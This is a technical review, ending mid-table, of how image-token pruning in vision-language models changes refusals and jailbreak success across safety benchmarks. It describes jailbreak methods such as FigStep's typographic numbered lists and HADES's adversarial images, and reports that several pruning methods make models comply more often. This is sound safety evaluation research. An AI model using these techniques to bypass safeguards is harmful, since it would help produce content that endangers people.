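# How Visual Token Pruning Changes Refusal and Safety Behavior in Vision-Language Models

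## How image tokens are pruned and how refusal is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can ask it a question about a photograph or a scanned page. Other parts of the system first convert the image into a series of vectors, called image tokens, that the language model can use. These usually outnumber the words of the question several times over, and processing them all takes a lot of computation. Token pruning reduces that computation by discarding some of the image tokens during inference, while the model is answering.

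Developers also train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway, and images have proved effective as jailbreaks. Since pruning changes what reaches the language model from the image, it may also change whether the model refuses. It's hard to predict whether pruning will lead to more refusals or fewer, because the discarded tokens might carry the harmful request itself, harmless parts of the image that affect how the model treats the request, or nothing that affects refusal.

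### From image patches to tokens

Most open vision-language models share one layout, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, set out step by step. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector of features for each. A projector, often a very small network, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are the image tokens, one per patch. The system lines them up with the tokens of the user's text, and the language model processes the whole sequence. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024) puts this in one line:

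$$y = M([W \cdot E(i),\ t])$$

Here $i$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $W$ the projector, $t$ the text, $M$ the language model and $y$ the answer. $M$ is usually an off-the-shelf model already trained by its developers to refuse harmful text. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) points out that the assembled system often gets no such training as a whole. The language model's original refusal training used text without image tokens.

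LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many pruning experiments use, turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 image tokens, a grid of 24 by 24. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accompanying text is typically fewer than 100 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, works at higher resolution and produces up to 2,880 image tokens. For video, one model turns a clip of 128 frames into more than 18,000 tokens.

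The number of image tokens affects how much computation the model needs for attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. In each layer, the language model compares every token with the tokens before it and gives each of them a positive weight, with the weights summing to one. The token then receives a weighted average of the others' content, so a large weight from a word to an image patch means that the patch contributes a lot to how the model represents that word. Because the model compares tokens in pairs, the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. With 100 text tokens, cutting the image tokens from 576 to 144 shortens the sequence from 676 to 244 and removes about 87% of the pairs.

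Attention accounts for only part of a model's computation, but pruning image tokens also greatly reduces the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with three quarters of its image tokens removed. Computation fell from 8.79 to 2.22 trillion operations, and latency fell from 94 to 56 milliseconds. Peak memory fell only from 14.66 to 14.51 gigabytes, because the model's weights take up most of it and token pruning doesn't change them. Token pruning deletes parts of a single input, whereas weight pruning deletes parameters from the model for every future input. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studies how weight pruning affects safety.

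### Choosing which tokens to keep

Pruning works at all because images are repetitive. Neighboring patches of sky are nearly duplicates, and a given question often concerns only a small part of the picture. A pruning method therefore gives every image token an importance score, ranks the tokens and keeps the top $K$. In the notation of Wang and colleagues:

$$V_{keep} = \{\, v_i \in V : \Phi(v_i, C) \ge \gamma_K \,\}$$

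$V$ is the full set of image tokens and $\Phi$ is the importance score. The threshold $\gamma_K$ is set so that exactly $K$ tokens pass. At a pruning rate of 75%, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 144 of its 576 image tokens. $C$ is whatever the score takes into account, which differs between families of methods.

In vision-centric pruning, $C$ comes from the image alone, so the method keeps the same patches of a given image whatever the user asks. A token's score is proportional to the attention it receives from other tokens inside the vision encoder. Many encoders add an extra token that summarizes the whole image, and its attention to each patch is a convenient score. FasterVLM ranks tokens this way, while HiPrune uses attention from several levels of the encoder. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, who developed FasterVLM, found that the top 20% of image tokens receive about 80% of the summary token's attention,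 so the ranking separates tokens sharply. The ranking also favors foreground objects. Their later method, VisPruner, compensates by reserving part of the quota for tokens that differ from one another, which keeps some of the background.

Text-guided pruning brings in the user's words. A common version of the score, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues define it for image token $j$, is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} a_{i,j}$$

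where $R$ is a chosen set of text tokens and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from text token $i$ to image token $j$. In plain words, a patch scores highly if the text attends to it strongly on average. FastV, an early method, drops the low scorers after the second layer of the language model. SparseVLM first filters distracting words out of the prompt and then prunes in stages. TRIM also filters image tokens by their relevance to the instruction. Two questions about one photograph can thus leave different patches behind, though the score responds to more than meaning: Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that text tokens in the early layers favor image tokens near them in the sequence, which come from the bottom of the picture.

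Some newer methods get the score from outside the main model. *IF-Prune* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which a small vision-language model supplies the importance map for a larger one.

In learned-query compression, a few trained vectors, called queries, attend to all the image tokens and gather their content into the same small number of new vectors, which go to the language model in place of the originals. LLaVA-Mini reduces 576 tokens to one (99.8%), and MQT-LLaVA leaves about four at the 99.3% reduction that Wang and colleagues tested. They describe these systems with the same formula as pruning, with the trained queries as $C$, but no original token is kept and every patch can contribute to the new vectors. FastV and FasterVLM can be switched on and off in an unchanged LLaVA-1.5, whereas LLaVA-Mini had its own training. If LLaVA-Mini refuses more often than LLaVA-1.5,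 compression is therefore only one possible reason.

### Where the cut falls

VisPruner removes tokens before the language model starts. It scores them using the encoder, so the language model never has to compute attention over the full set and can still use fast attention routines that don't expose attention weights. FastV needs the language model's own attention, so all the tokens have to pass through that model's first layers. *QuietPrune*, by Gao, Zhao and colleagues, prunes even earlier, inside the vision encoder, using the question as a guide. Its adapter is designed to address the loss of meaning that pruning this early can cause.

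When a method prunes at a layer of the language model, it passes only the kept tokens to the next layer, in their original order. If it prunes again at a later layer, it ranks only the remaining tokens. Discarded tokens are never restored, so later layers cannot use them, even if they would have become relevant as the answer developed.

An image token pruned at a middle layer may still influence the answer, because the text tokens have already attended to it in every earlier layer. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* that text tokens gradually absorb visual information this way. If so, a harmful word in the image could still affect the answer after all its tokens are pruned at layer 14. If the same tokens are pruned before the first layer, the language model gets no information from them.

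### What the benchmarks contain

Safety benchmarks for these models consist of requests that a model should decline, each paired with an image. The benchmarks differ in how much of the harmful request is in the image, which determines how much pruning can affect the request.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench* by having GPT-4 write 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios. They extracted the key phrase from each question and made three images of it, giving 5,040 question-image pairs: a picture from an image generator, the phrase in black letters on white, and the two stacked. They also took the phrase out of the question, so a request for steps to make a bomb becomes a request for steps to make "this product", with the missing word in the image. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with all its image tokens, attacks succeeded 41% of the time when the original questions came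 as plain text, 45% with the generated picture, and 72% with the lettering. Adding the picture to the lettering barely changed the success rate.

The average combines different kinds of scenarios. In five of them, which cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, a response can count as unsafe because the model voiced a political opinion or left out a disclaimer. These five scenarios hold 42% of the questions, and LLaVA-1.5 already failed between 79% and 95% of the time on them from text alone, which leaves little room for pruning to raise the failure rate.

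The FigStep attack puts nearly the whole request in the image. Gong and colleagues collected 500 questions, 50 on each of ten forbidden topics, and rephrased each as a heading such as "Steps to…" followed by an empty list numbered 1 to 3. The image shows the heading and list in black type on white. The text prompt, which is harmless by itself, points out that the list is empty and asks the model to fill it in. Across six open models, the attack succeeded on 82.5% of the questions, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions as text. In a smaller test, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied in 92% of cases when given both the image and the prompt, and in 4% when given the image alone.

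Two benchmarks are called SafeBench. Gong and colleagues gave that name to their question set, and Gu and colleagues use it for the benchmark, but Wang and colleagues call the same benchmark FigStep. *SafeBench* (2024) is a different benchmark with its own harmful queries.

HADES, the attack from *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, also moves the harmful part of the request from the text into the image. Gu and colleagues describe its 750 examples, which cover five scenarios, including self-harm and financial crime. Each image combines the harmful words as lettering, a malicious picture from an image generator, and an adversarial image that pushes the model toward an affirmative reply. Pruning could remove any one of these parts and leave the others.

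JailBreakV-28K, from *JailBreakV* (2024), tests whether jailbreaks written for text-only models carry over to vision-language models, so the image often matters less. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that 20,000 of the benchmark's inputs are text-based jailbreaks and 8,000 are image-based. Pruning image tokens cannot remove the attack from the text-based inputs, so if it changes the results on them, it must do so in some other way.

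### How researchers score the answers

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies, so a lower rate is safer. Wang and colleagues judged compliance differently for each benchmark. For MM-SafetyBench, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refusal. For FigStep, a keyword filter first identified refusals, and GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the model had carried out the instruction in the image. For JailBreakV-28K, they used Llama Guard, a classifier trained to flag unsafe content.

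These choices change the measured rates a lot. On FigStep, Gong and colleagues report a rate of 84.0% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, while Wang and colleagues report 51.6% for the same model with every image token kept (full-token inference). Gong's team read the answers by hand and counted an attack on a question as successful if any of five attempts worked. The repeats probably explain only part of the gap, since a single attempt gave 82% for LLaVA in one of their tests. Comparisons between pruned and unpruned runs are therefore most reliable within one study that uses one judge.

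The refuse-to-answer rate is the share of responses that keyword matching flags as containing a refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". This method is transparent and takes little compute, but it is crude. A list of 17 patterns in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) includes "I refuse" but also "I do not", which would match "I do not see any text in the image". Keyword matching would also miss a polite redirection that contains no stock phrase.

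Gu and colleagues also report the harmless output rate. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, compares the original malicious request with the answer and scores the answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only a score of 1 counts as harmless. An answer that gives a warning and some general information scores 2, so the harmless output rate is not simply 100% minus the attack success rate. The judge can also give a 0 when the model fails to understand the harmful request and answers with something irrelevant. Gu and colleagues added this score because compression can remove the harmful information, and they did not want to count the resulting irrelevant answers as successful defenses.

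On 100 answers that people had also labeled, the keyword measure agreed with the human labels 89% of the time and the judge 96%. The two measures can differ much more on individual benchmarks. For the unpruned Qwen2.5-VL on HADES, the keyword-based refuse-to-answer rate is 8.5%, while the judge's harmless output rate is 60.8%, so keywords alone are weak evidence for claims about refusals on HADES. On FigStep's questions, the two rates are close, at 19.0% and 20.3%.

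A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* also tested harmless questions. Most of its models wrongly refused fewer than 5% of them as text alone, but between 10% and 60% when the input included an image of rendered text. If pruning raises the refusal rate on a set of purely harmful requests, the model may have become better at recognizing harm, or only more likely to refuse any input containing an image of text. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing harmless requests as well.

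### Refusing, complying and missing the harm

A model that receives a harmful request through an image can recognize the harm and refuse, understand the request and comply, or miss the harmful content because it cannot read it or because pruning removed its tokens. The metrics differ widely in how they score this last case.

| What happens | Attack success rate | Refuse-to-answer rate | Harmless output rate |
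| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model recognizes the harm and refuses | Failed attack | Refusal, if the wording matches | Refusal (score 1) |
| The model recognizes the request and complies | Successful attack | No refusal | No refusal |
| The harmful content does not register | Usually a failed attack | Usually no refusal | No refusal (score 0) |

If pruning removes the text from a FigStep image, the attack success rate and both refusal measures fall. The lower attack success rate makes the model look safer, while the lower refusal measures make it look less safe, even though its readiness to refuse a request it can read may not have changed.

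This problem predates the work on pruning. Liu and colleagues found that some models seemed robust on MM-SafetyBench because they misread the image or described it instead of following the instruction. IDEFICS, for instance, stayed safe by producing irrelevant text. They therefore began reporting a refusal rate alongside the attack success rate, and none of the models they tested had both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate. Gong and colleagues found the same problem with CogVLM, which complied with only 8.2% of their typed questions. Most of its other answers were confused, such as a remark that the image mentioned no specific method. Under the FigStep attack, which gave it an image it could use, it complied with 87%.

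A single answer can also leave it unclear whether the model complied with a harmful request or failed to detect the harm. Wang and colleagues show a case from MM-SafetyBench in which the image concerns military vehicles or weapons and the text asks for steps to perform the activity shown. The pruned model replied with a generic plan for developing a product, from research through design to prototyping. They present this as a successful jailbreak, but a model that had recognized little more than a product of some kind could equally have given the same reply.

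How much it matters that a model misses harmful content depends on what the model is used for. Someone trying to extract weapon instructions gets nothing useful from a model that cannot read the request. But if a platform relies on the model to flag violent images, missing one is a failure, and neither the attack success rate nor the refusal measures were designed to count it.

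## Safety benchmarks run with and without pruning

Two 2026 studies tested published compression methods on harmful requests and compared the results with full-token inference. Wang and colleagues (ICML) found that most methods made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to comply. Gu and colleagues (ACM Multimedia) tested other methods on two newer models and found that refusals went up on some benchmarks and down on others.

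### LLaVA-1.5 with a quarter of its image tokens

Wang and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, first with all its image tokens and then with six methods that rank the tokens and discard the lowest 75%. They also tested a control that discarded 75% at random, and two learned-query models, which compress far more heavily. For each setup, they averaged the attack success rate over the three safety benchmarks. They measured usefulness as the average score on four general benchmarks: MMBench, MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench and ScienceQA.

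| Method | Type | Reduction in image tokens | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-token inference | None | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | Control | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| TRIM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
| SparseVLM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| FitPrune | Text-guided | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
| HiPrune | Vision-centric | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
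| PruMerge | Vision-centric | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | Vision-centric | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| MQT-LLaVA | Learned-query | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Learned-query | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

All six ranking methods raised the attack success rate, by between 5.8 and 9.2 percentage points, but the increase varied by benchmark. Under FasterVLM, the rate rose from 59.4% to 72.0% on MM-SafetyBench and from 51.6% to 63.0% on FigStep, but only from 51.1% to 54.6% on JailBreakV-28K. TRIM's results varied less, at 65.9%, 62.2% and 58.9% on the same three benchmarks. Five ranking methods have separate figures for each benchmark, and under all but TRIM, the rate changed least on JailBreakV-28K. That makes sense because most of that benchmark's inputs carry the attack in the text.

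Nearly all the rates that Wang and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/504 for MM-SafetyBench and of 1/280 for JailBreakV-28K, so they seem to have run a tenth of the first benchmark and a hundredth of the second, along with FigStep's 500 questions. With samples of that size, the standard error of the three-benchmark average is about 1.4 points. A rise of 6 to 9 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but HiPrune's 1.8-point rise on JailBreakV-28K could easily be noise, and so could the 1.3-point drop under random pruning.

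As a control, random pruning removed as many tokens as the ranking methods did but barely changed the attack success rate, which was slightly lower on MM-SafetyBench (56.8%) and FigStep (50.0%) and slightly higher on JailBreakV-28K (51.4%). When the researchers varied the random pruning rate on MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate stayed between 55.6% and 60.1% for pruning rates from 50% to 80%, then fell at more extreme rates. So a shorter sequence of image tokens doesn't by itself make LLaVA-1.5 comply more often. The increase under the ranking methods must come from which tokens they keep, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the loss of harmless background.

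Random pruning also did respectably on usefulness. It cost 1.4 points, which is less than SparseVLM or PruMerge cost.

### Safety falls before usefulness does

Wang and colleagues also varied the pruning rate of the ranking methods. As the rate went from 0% to 80%, the attack success rate rose substantially while usefulness stayed roughly level. Both dropped sharply, by about 40%, only above 95%, when too little of the image remained for the model to use. They conclude that the added compliance isn't a side effect of a generally weakened model.

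The usual way to approve a pruning method for deployment is to check that benchmark scores hold up. FasterVLM would easily pass that check because usefulness fell by only 0.2 points, even though the attack success rate rose by 9.2 points.

However, the four usefulness benchmarks may not be very sensitive to what pruning removes. If a model can lose three quarters of its image tokens at random and drop only 1.4 points, the questions can't depend much on fine visual detail. *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence of this for ScienceQA. Reducing the image tokens in its model, MQT-LLaVA, from 256 to two lowered the ScienceQA score only from 67.6 to 65.0, whereas the score on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, fell from 76.8 to 61.0.

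The averages also obscure changes on individual benchmarks. PruMerge lowered the MM-Vet score from 36.2 to 29.6, and TRIM lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 4 points while raising the MMBench score by 2. The results therefore support a slightly narrower claim than the one Wang and colleagues make: a pruned model can become noticeably less safe while its scores on common general benchmarks hardly change. These four benchmarks do little to test whether the same pruning rates would have made the model worse at reading small text or dense charts.

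### Text-guided and vision-centric methods compared

The three text-guided methods average 62.7% and the three vision-centric methods 61.6%. Wang and colleagues single out text-guided pruning as the most harmful family on average, but the 1.1-point gap is smaller than the standard error of a single method's average. The worst method, FasterVLM, is vision-centric. HiPrune accounts for nearly the whole gap, since the other two vision-centric methods average 62.6%.

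Whether text-guided or vision-centric methods are safer also depends on the benchmark. Two of the text-guided methods, TRIM and FitPrune, have separate figures for each benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, these two were safer than the vision-centric methods, averaging 68.7% against 70.5%. They were slightly less safe on FigStep (61.7% against 60.3%) and less safe by 3.7 points on JailBreakV-28K. With three methods in each family and apparently 280 inputs from JailBreakV-28K, there isn't a good case for preferring either family on safety grounds.

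### Why the learned-query results are hard to interpret

LLaVA-Mini complied with 32.0% of the harmful requests, MQT-LLaVA with 46.8%, and LLaVA-1.5 with 54.0%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that heavy compression can improve safety. But LLaVA-Mini and MQT-LLaVA also had their own training, which may account for some of the difference.

Hu and colleagues built MQT-LLaVA from the same vision encoder and the same family of language model (Vicuna-1.5) as LLaVA-1.5, but replaced LLaVA-1.5's small projector with a query transformer, which compresses the image tokens. They first trained only the query transformer, on 558,000 examples, and then trained it together with the language model for two passes over 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. At each step of this second stage, they gave the language model only the first $m$ image tokens, with $m$ chosen at random up to 256.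 MQT-LLaVA's language model therefore has different weights from LLaVA-1.5's, and fine-tuning can change what a model refuses even when nobody intends it to.

MQT-LLaVA also receives much less visual information at the setting Wang and colleagues used, which leaves about four tokens. According to Hu and colleagues, cutting its visual tokens from 256 to four lowers the model's VQAv2 score from 76.8 to 64.1 and its MM-Vet score from 29.8 to 20.2. Some of the attacks may have failed only because the model couldn't recognize the request.

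That explanation works less well for LLaVA-Mini, whose usefulness score was slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5's. *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model also reads text in photographs nearly as well, scoring 57.0 on TextVQA against 58.2 for LLaVA-1.5. It can do this with one image token because the language model also receives visual information through the words of the user's prompt. Before the image tokens are compressed, those words pass through four extra transformer layers in which they can attend to every image token. Removing these layers while keeping the single token lowered the score on GQA, another set of questions about photographs, from 60.9 to 54.2. The 99.8% reduction in image tokens therefore greatly overstates how much visual information LLaVA-Mini discards.

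Zhang, Fang and colleagues also changed the training. Their main version used the same training data as LLaVA-1.5, but in the second stage they trained the language model together with the compression module and the extra layers. They built another version on a different language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained it on about 3 million examples. The paper links to this version's weights. Wang and colleagues don't say which version they tested. If it was the Llama version, its lower attack success rate could come largely from Meta's refusal training of Llama 3.1 and have little to do with images.

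MQT-LLaVA makes it fairly simple to separate these causes, because the same weights can run with any number of image tokens up to 256. If its attack success rate were much higher at 256 tokens than at four, compression would be responsible for the difference, though one would still need to check whether the model had understood the requests. Wang and colleagues compare it only with LLaVA-1.5, so their result shows that a model with very few image tokens can refuse more often than LLaVA-1.5, but not that compression is the reason.

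### Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision

Gu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions of two more recent open models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. They designed their own pruning method as a defense and tested four existing compression methods as baselines. FastV prunes once, early in the language model. PDrop (PyramidDrop) prunes in stages at successively deeper layers. Average pooling replaces groups of neighboring tokens with their mean, and VTW (visual tokens withdrawal) removes every image token after a chosen layer.

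The benchmarks were SafeBench (the FigStep images), HADES, and MM-SafetyBench. Each cell below gives the refuse-to-answer rate, from keyword matching, and then the harmless output rate, from the judge model. For both, higher means more refusals.

| Model and method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, all tokens | 19.0 / 20.3 | 8.5 / 60.8 | 33.7 / 38.9 | 20.4 / 40.0 |
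| with FastV | 0.0 / 3.5 | 29.8 / 72.6 | 38.2 / 43.3 | 22.7 / 39.8 |
| with PDrop | 4.5 / 7.5 | 20.2 / 67.6 | 38.6 / 42.4 | 21.1 / 39.1 |
| with average pooling | 16.3 / 16.5 | 8.1 / 61.5 | 34.9 / 39.8 | 19.8 / 39.3 |
| with VTW | 5.3 / 9.8 | 26.4 / 45.4 | 33.8 / 40.9 | 21.8 / 32.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, all tokens | 16.4 / 13.6 | 6.7 / 34.3 | 23.3 / 30.5 | 15.5 / 26.1 |
| with FastV | 18.4 / 19.8 | 6.8 / 32.0 | 25.1 / 30.5 | 16.8 / 27.5 |
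| with PDrop | 0.0 / 2.0 | 8.9 / 36.0 | 26.4 / 32.9 | 11.8 / 23.6 |
| with average pooling | 21.4 / 23.0 | 12.8 / 40.0 | 29.7 / 32.7 | 21.3 / 31.9 |
| with VTW | 7.4 / 0.6 | 14.1 / 30.3 | 34.3 / 34.8 | 18.6 / 21.9 |

FastV barely changed Qwen2.5-VL's average harmless output rate, which was 40.0% before pruning and 39.8% after, but it had large and opposite effects on individual benchmarks. The refuse-to-answer rate fell from 19% to zero on SafeBench and rose from 8.5% to 29.8% on HADES. The judge model's scores moved in the same directions, falling by 17 points on SafeBench and rising by 12 on HADES. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the loss of nearly all refusals for one kind of attack.

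The loss on SafeBench probably isn't because Qwen2.5-VL could no longer read the images. With FastV, it still scored 799 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, compared with 861 without pruning. This evidence is indirect because FigStep's instructions are in large type and OCRBench is a different task. Gu and colleagues link the loss to how early FastV prunes.

FastV had no such effect on LLaVA-OneVision, where the harmless output rate on SafeBench rose from 13.6% to 19.8%. PDrop eliminated nearly all of that model's SafeBench refusals. So even on a single benchmark, whether a pruning method is safe depends on the model.

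On LLaVA-OneVision, average pooling was the only existing method that raised both measures on all three benchmarks. Like learned-query compression, it blends tokens instead of choosing among them. Blending does not protect every model, since pooling slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on SafeBench and made hardly any difference elsewhere.

With VTW, Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on HADES rose 18 points when measured by keyword matching, but its rate of proper refusals fell 15 points when measured by the judge model. The judge model's result deserves more weight because it agreed with human labels more often, but a study that used only keyword matching would have reported an improvement.

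When Gu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the benchmarks, the rates varied with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on SafeBench and 0.6 on MM-SafetyBench, so small changes in the table mean little. The changes on SafeBench and HADES are far larger than that.

With DART, a newer pruning method, Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on SafeBench fell from 19% to 11%. DART was tested only on this benchmark and only with the keyword measure. It damaged the model's reading much more than FastV did, with an OCRBench score of 573, yet the model kept more of its refusals than it did with FastV.

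### How far the two studies agree

| | Wang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision |
| Metric | Attack success rate | Refuse-to-answer rate, harmless output rate |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini, with a keyword filter on FigStep; Llama Guard on JailBreakV-28K | Keyword matching; GPT-5 mini |
| Full-token baseline | 54.0% attack success | Harmless output of 40.0% (Qwen2.5-VL) and 26.1% (LLaVA-OneVision) |
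| Existing methods | Six ranking methods, two learned-query models | FastV, PDrop, average pooling, VTW, DART |

The two studies have no model and no compression method in common. They do overlap on FigStep's images and on MM-SafetyBench.

The results on FigStep's images mostly agree, with models behaving less safely after pruning. LLaVA-1.5 complied 6 to 11 points more often under all five ranking methods for which FigStep results are reported separately. Qwen2.5-VL refused less often under all five existing compression methods that Gu and colleagues tried on it, but LLaVA-OneVision refused more often under two of its four.

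The two studies' results on MM-SafetyBench seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking methods raised attack success by 6 to 13 points, whereas Gu and colleagues found that the harmless output rate stayed level or rose by up to 4 points on both models. The difference between the models might be enough to explain this. The metrics could also contribute, because many answers on MM-SafetyBench are neither refusals nor unsafe. If pruning turned some of those harmless answers into refusals and others into unsafe replies, attack success and refusals would both rise. Settling this would require computing both metrics on the same set of answers.

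The amount of pruning also differed. Wang and colleagues removed 75% of the image tokens under every ranking method. Gu and colleagues report that FastV reduced the image tokens Qwen2.5-VL processed, summed over its 28 layers, by 23%, from 16,128 to 12,384. Removing 75% after the second layer would have reduced the total by about 70%. Fairly light pruning was therefore enough to reduce Qwen2.5-VL's keyword refusals on SafeBench to zero, and FastV might look worse in a comparison at equal pruning rates.

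Neither study reports what happened to individual requests. An unchanged rate can mean that pruning had no effect, or that the model complied with some requests it had previously refused and refused an equal number it had previously complied with. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, avoid this problem by running every input with and without compression and counting compression-specific failures, which are inputs the model handles correctly with all its tokens but wrongly after compression. They apply the method to ordinary visual questions, but it would work equally well for refusals.

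### Models released since

Both safety studies date from 2026, but the models they test are older: LLaVA-1.5 (2023), LLaVA-OneVision (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL (2025), all in versions with about 7 billion parameters. These models were not very safe even before pruning. LLaVA-1.5 complied with more than half of the harmful requests. A model that refuses nearly everything on these benchmarks might have refusals robust enough to survive pruning, or it might have more refusals to lose. Neither study shows which is true.

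As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how image-token pruning affects refusals in newer open models. Researchers have pruned these models, but to measure accuracy. Li and colleagues include Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B in their accuracy tests. *When Text Matters* (2026) covers the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, along with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, on eight benchmarks of reading, reasoning and captioning.

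*Disagree to Prune* (2026) extends to larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B. When FastV kept only 10% of the image tokens, Qwen3-VL-32B's score on questions about scanned documents fell from 95.5 to 29.0, while its score on whether particular objects appear in a photograph fell only from 90.8 to 76.3. Heavy pruning seems to impair this model's reading much more than its general grasp of the picture. These results suggest that a safety test could start with typographic attacks, in which a harmful request is written into an image. Pruning might make the request illegible, or leave it just legible enough for the model to follow without recognizing the harm. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, report that degraded images can get past a model's safety training, though they study a different kind of compression.

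Research on other ways to save computation also gives reason to test each model separately. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines refusals after a model is compressed by weight pruning or quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies quantization to the intermediate results that a language model stores and reuses while it writes an answer. Across eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, safety behavior broke down abruptly, but the precision at which this happened varied widely, from 6 bits per number for a Qwen model to 2 bits for a Gemma model. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the breakdown in advance.

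## When pruning removes the harmful content itself

Because a model can't follow an instruction that it can't read, pruning can lower the attack success rate without making the model any more willing to refuse. A simple formula separates the two effects. Suppose the model understands a share $u$ of the requests and complies with a share $c$ of the ones it understands. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = u \times c$$

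as long as no answer to a misunderstood request counts as harmful. For example, a model might understand all of 100 requests and comply with 60. After pruning, it understands only 60 and complies with 42 of those. Its attack success rate has dropped from 60% to 42%, but it now complies with 70% of the requests it understands, up from 60%.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports figures that allow this correction, though the experiment didn't involve pruning. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.4% of harmful requests disguised as text riddles and 13.9% of those disguised as image riddles. But it also misunderstood 25% of the text riddles and 60% of the image ones. Among the riddles it understood, compliance was about 54% for text and 35% for images. The model was still less compliant with images after the correction, but the relative drop was about a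 third, compared with about two-thirds in the uncorrected figures.

### An unreadable instruction

Gu and colleagues show a FigStep image containing a request for the steps to create counterfeit certificates or diplomas, paired with the usual text prompt to fill in the empty list. When their pruning method removed 25% of the image tokens, Qwen2.5-VL wrote out the steps. When it removed 75%, the model refused, and its refusal mentioned counterfeit certificates, so it had clearly recognized the request.

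Suppose a harsher pruning method had made the lettering unreadable and the model had filled the list with three tips for planning a busy week. Under the FigStep rule that Wang and colleagues use, the keyword filter finds no refusal, and GPT-4o-mini then checks whether the model carried out the instruction in the image. The model didn't, so the answer counts as a failed attack and the pruned model looks safer. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, the same answer scores 0 for a failure to understand, and the pruned model looks no better at refusing.

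Wang and colleagues' rule isn't unusual. The rubric in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) also lists misinterpreting the image as a safe outcome, along with refusing and giving only vague information. Counting misinterpretation as safe is reasonable for measuring whether an attacker got anything useful. It's much less suitable for comparing a model with and without pruning, because pruning changes what the model can read.

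Some studies make the opposite mistake and treat every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so they would count the tips for planning a week as a jailbreak. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) criticizes this practice and proposes a third category, instruction non-following, for answers that neither refuse nor comply. That category would include the tips, but it would also include a deliberately evasive answer from a model that had understood the request, so it also fails to isolate cases where the model didn't see the harmful content.

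On MM-SafetyBench, it isn't clear whether losing image content makes a model look safer or less safe than it is. Wang and colleagues' judge has no label for a misunderstanding, so it would presumably count an irrelevant answer as safe. But it counted the generic product-development plan as a jailbreak, although a model with almost no information from the image could also have written it.

### Random pruning at extreme rates

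Wang and colleagues tested random pruning on MM-SafetyBench, keeping progressively less of the image. The last column below, added for illustration, is the calculated chance that random pruning completely removes a word that covers 20 visual tokens.

| Pruning rate | Image tokens left | Attack success rate | Chance that a 20-token word disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 576 | 59.4% | 0% |
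| 50% | 288 | 60.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 230 | 59.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 173 | 58.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 115 | 55.6% | About 1% |
| 90% | 58 | 52.2% | About 12% |
| 95% | 29 | 43.7% | About 35% |
| 99% | 6 | 34.9% | About 80% |

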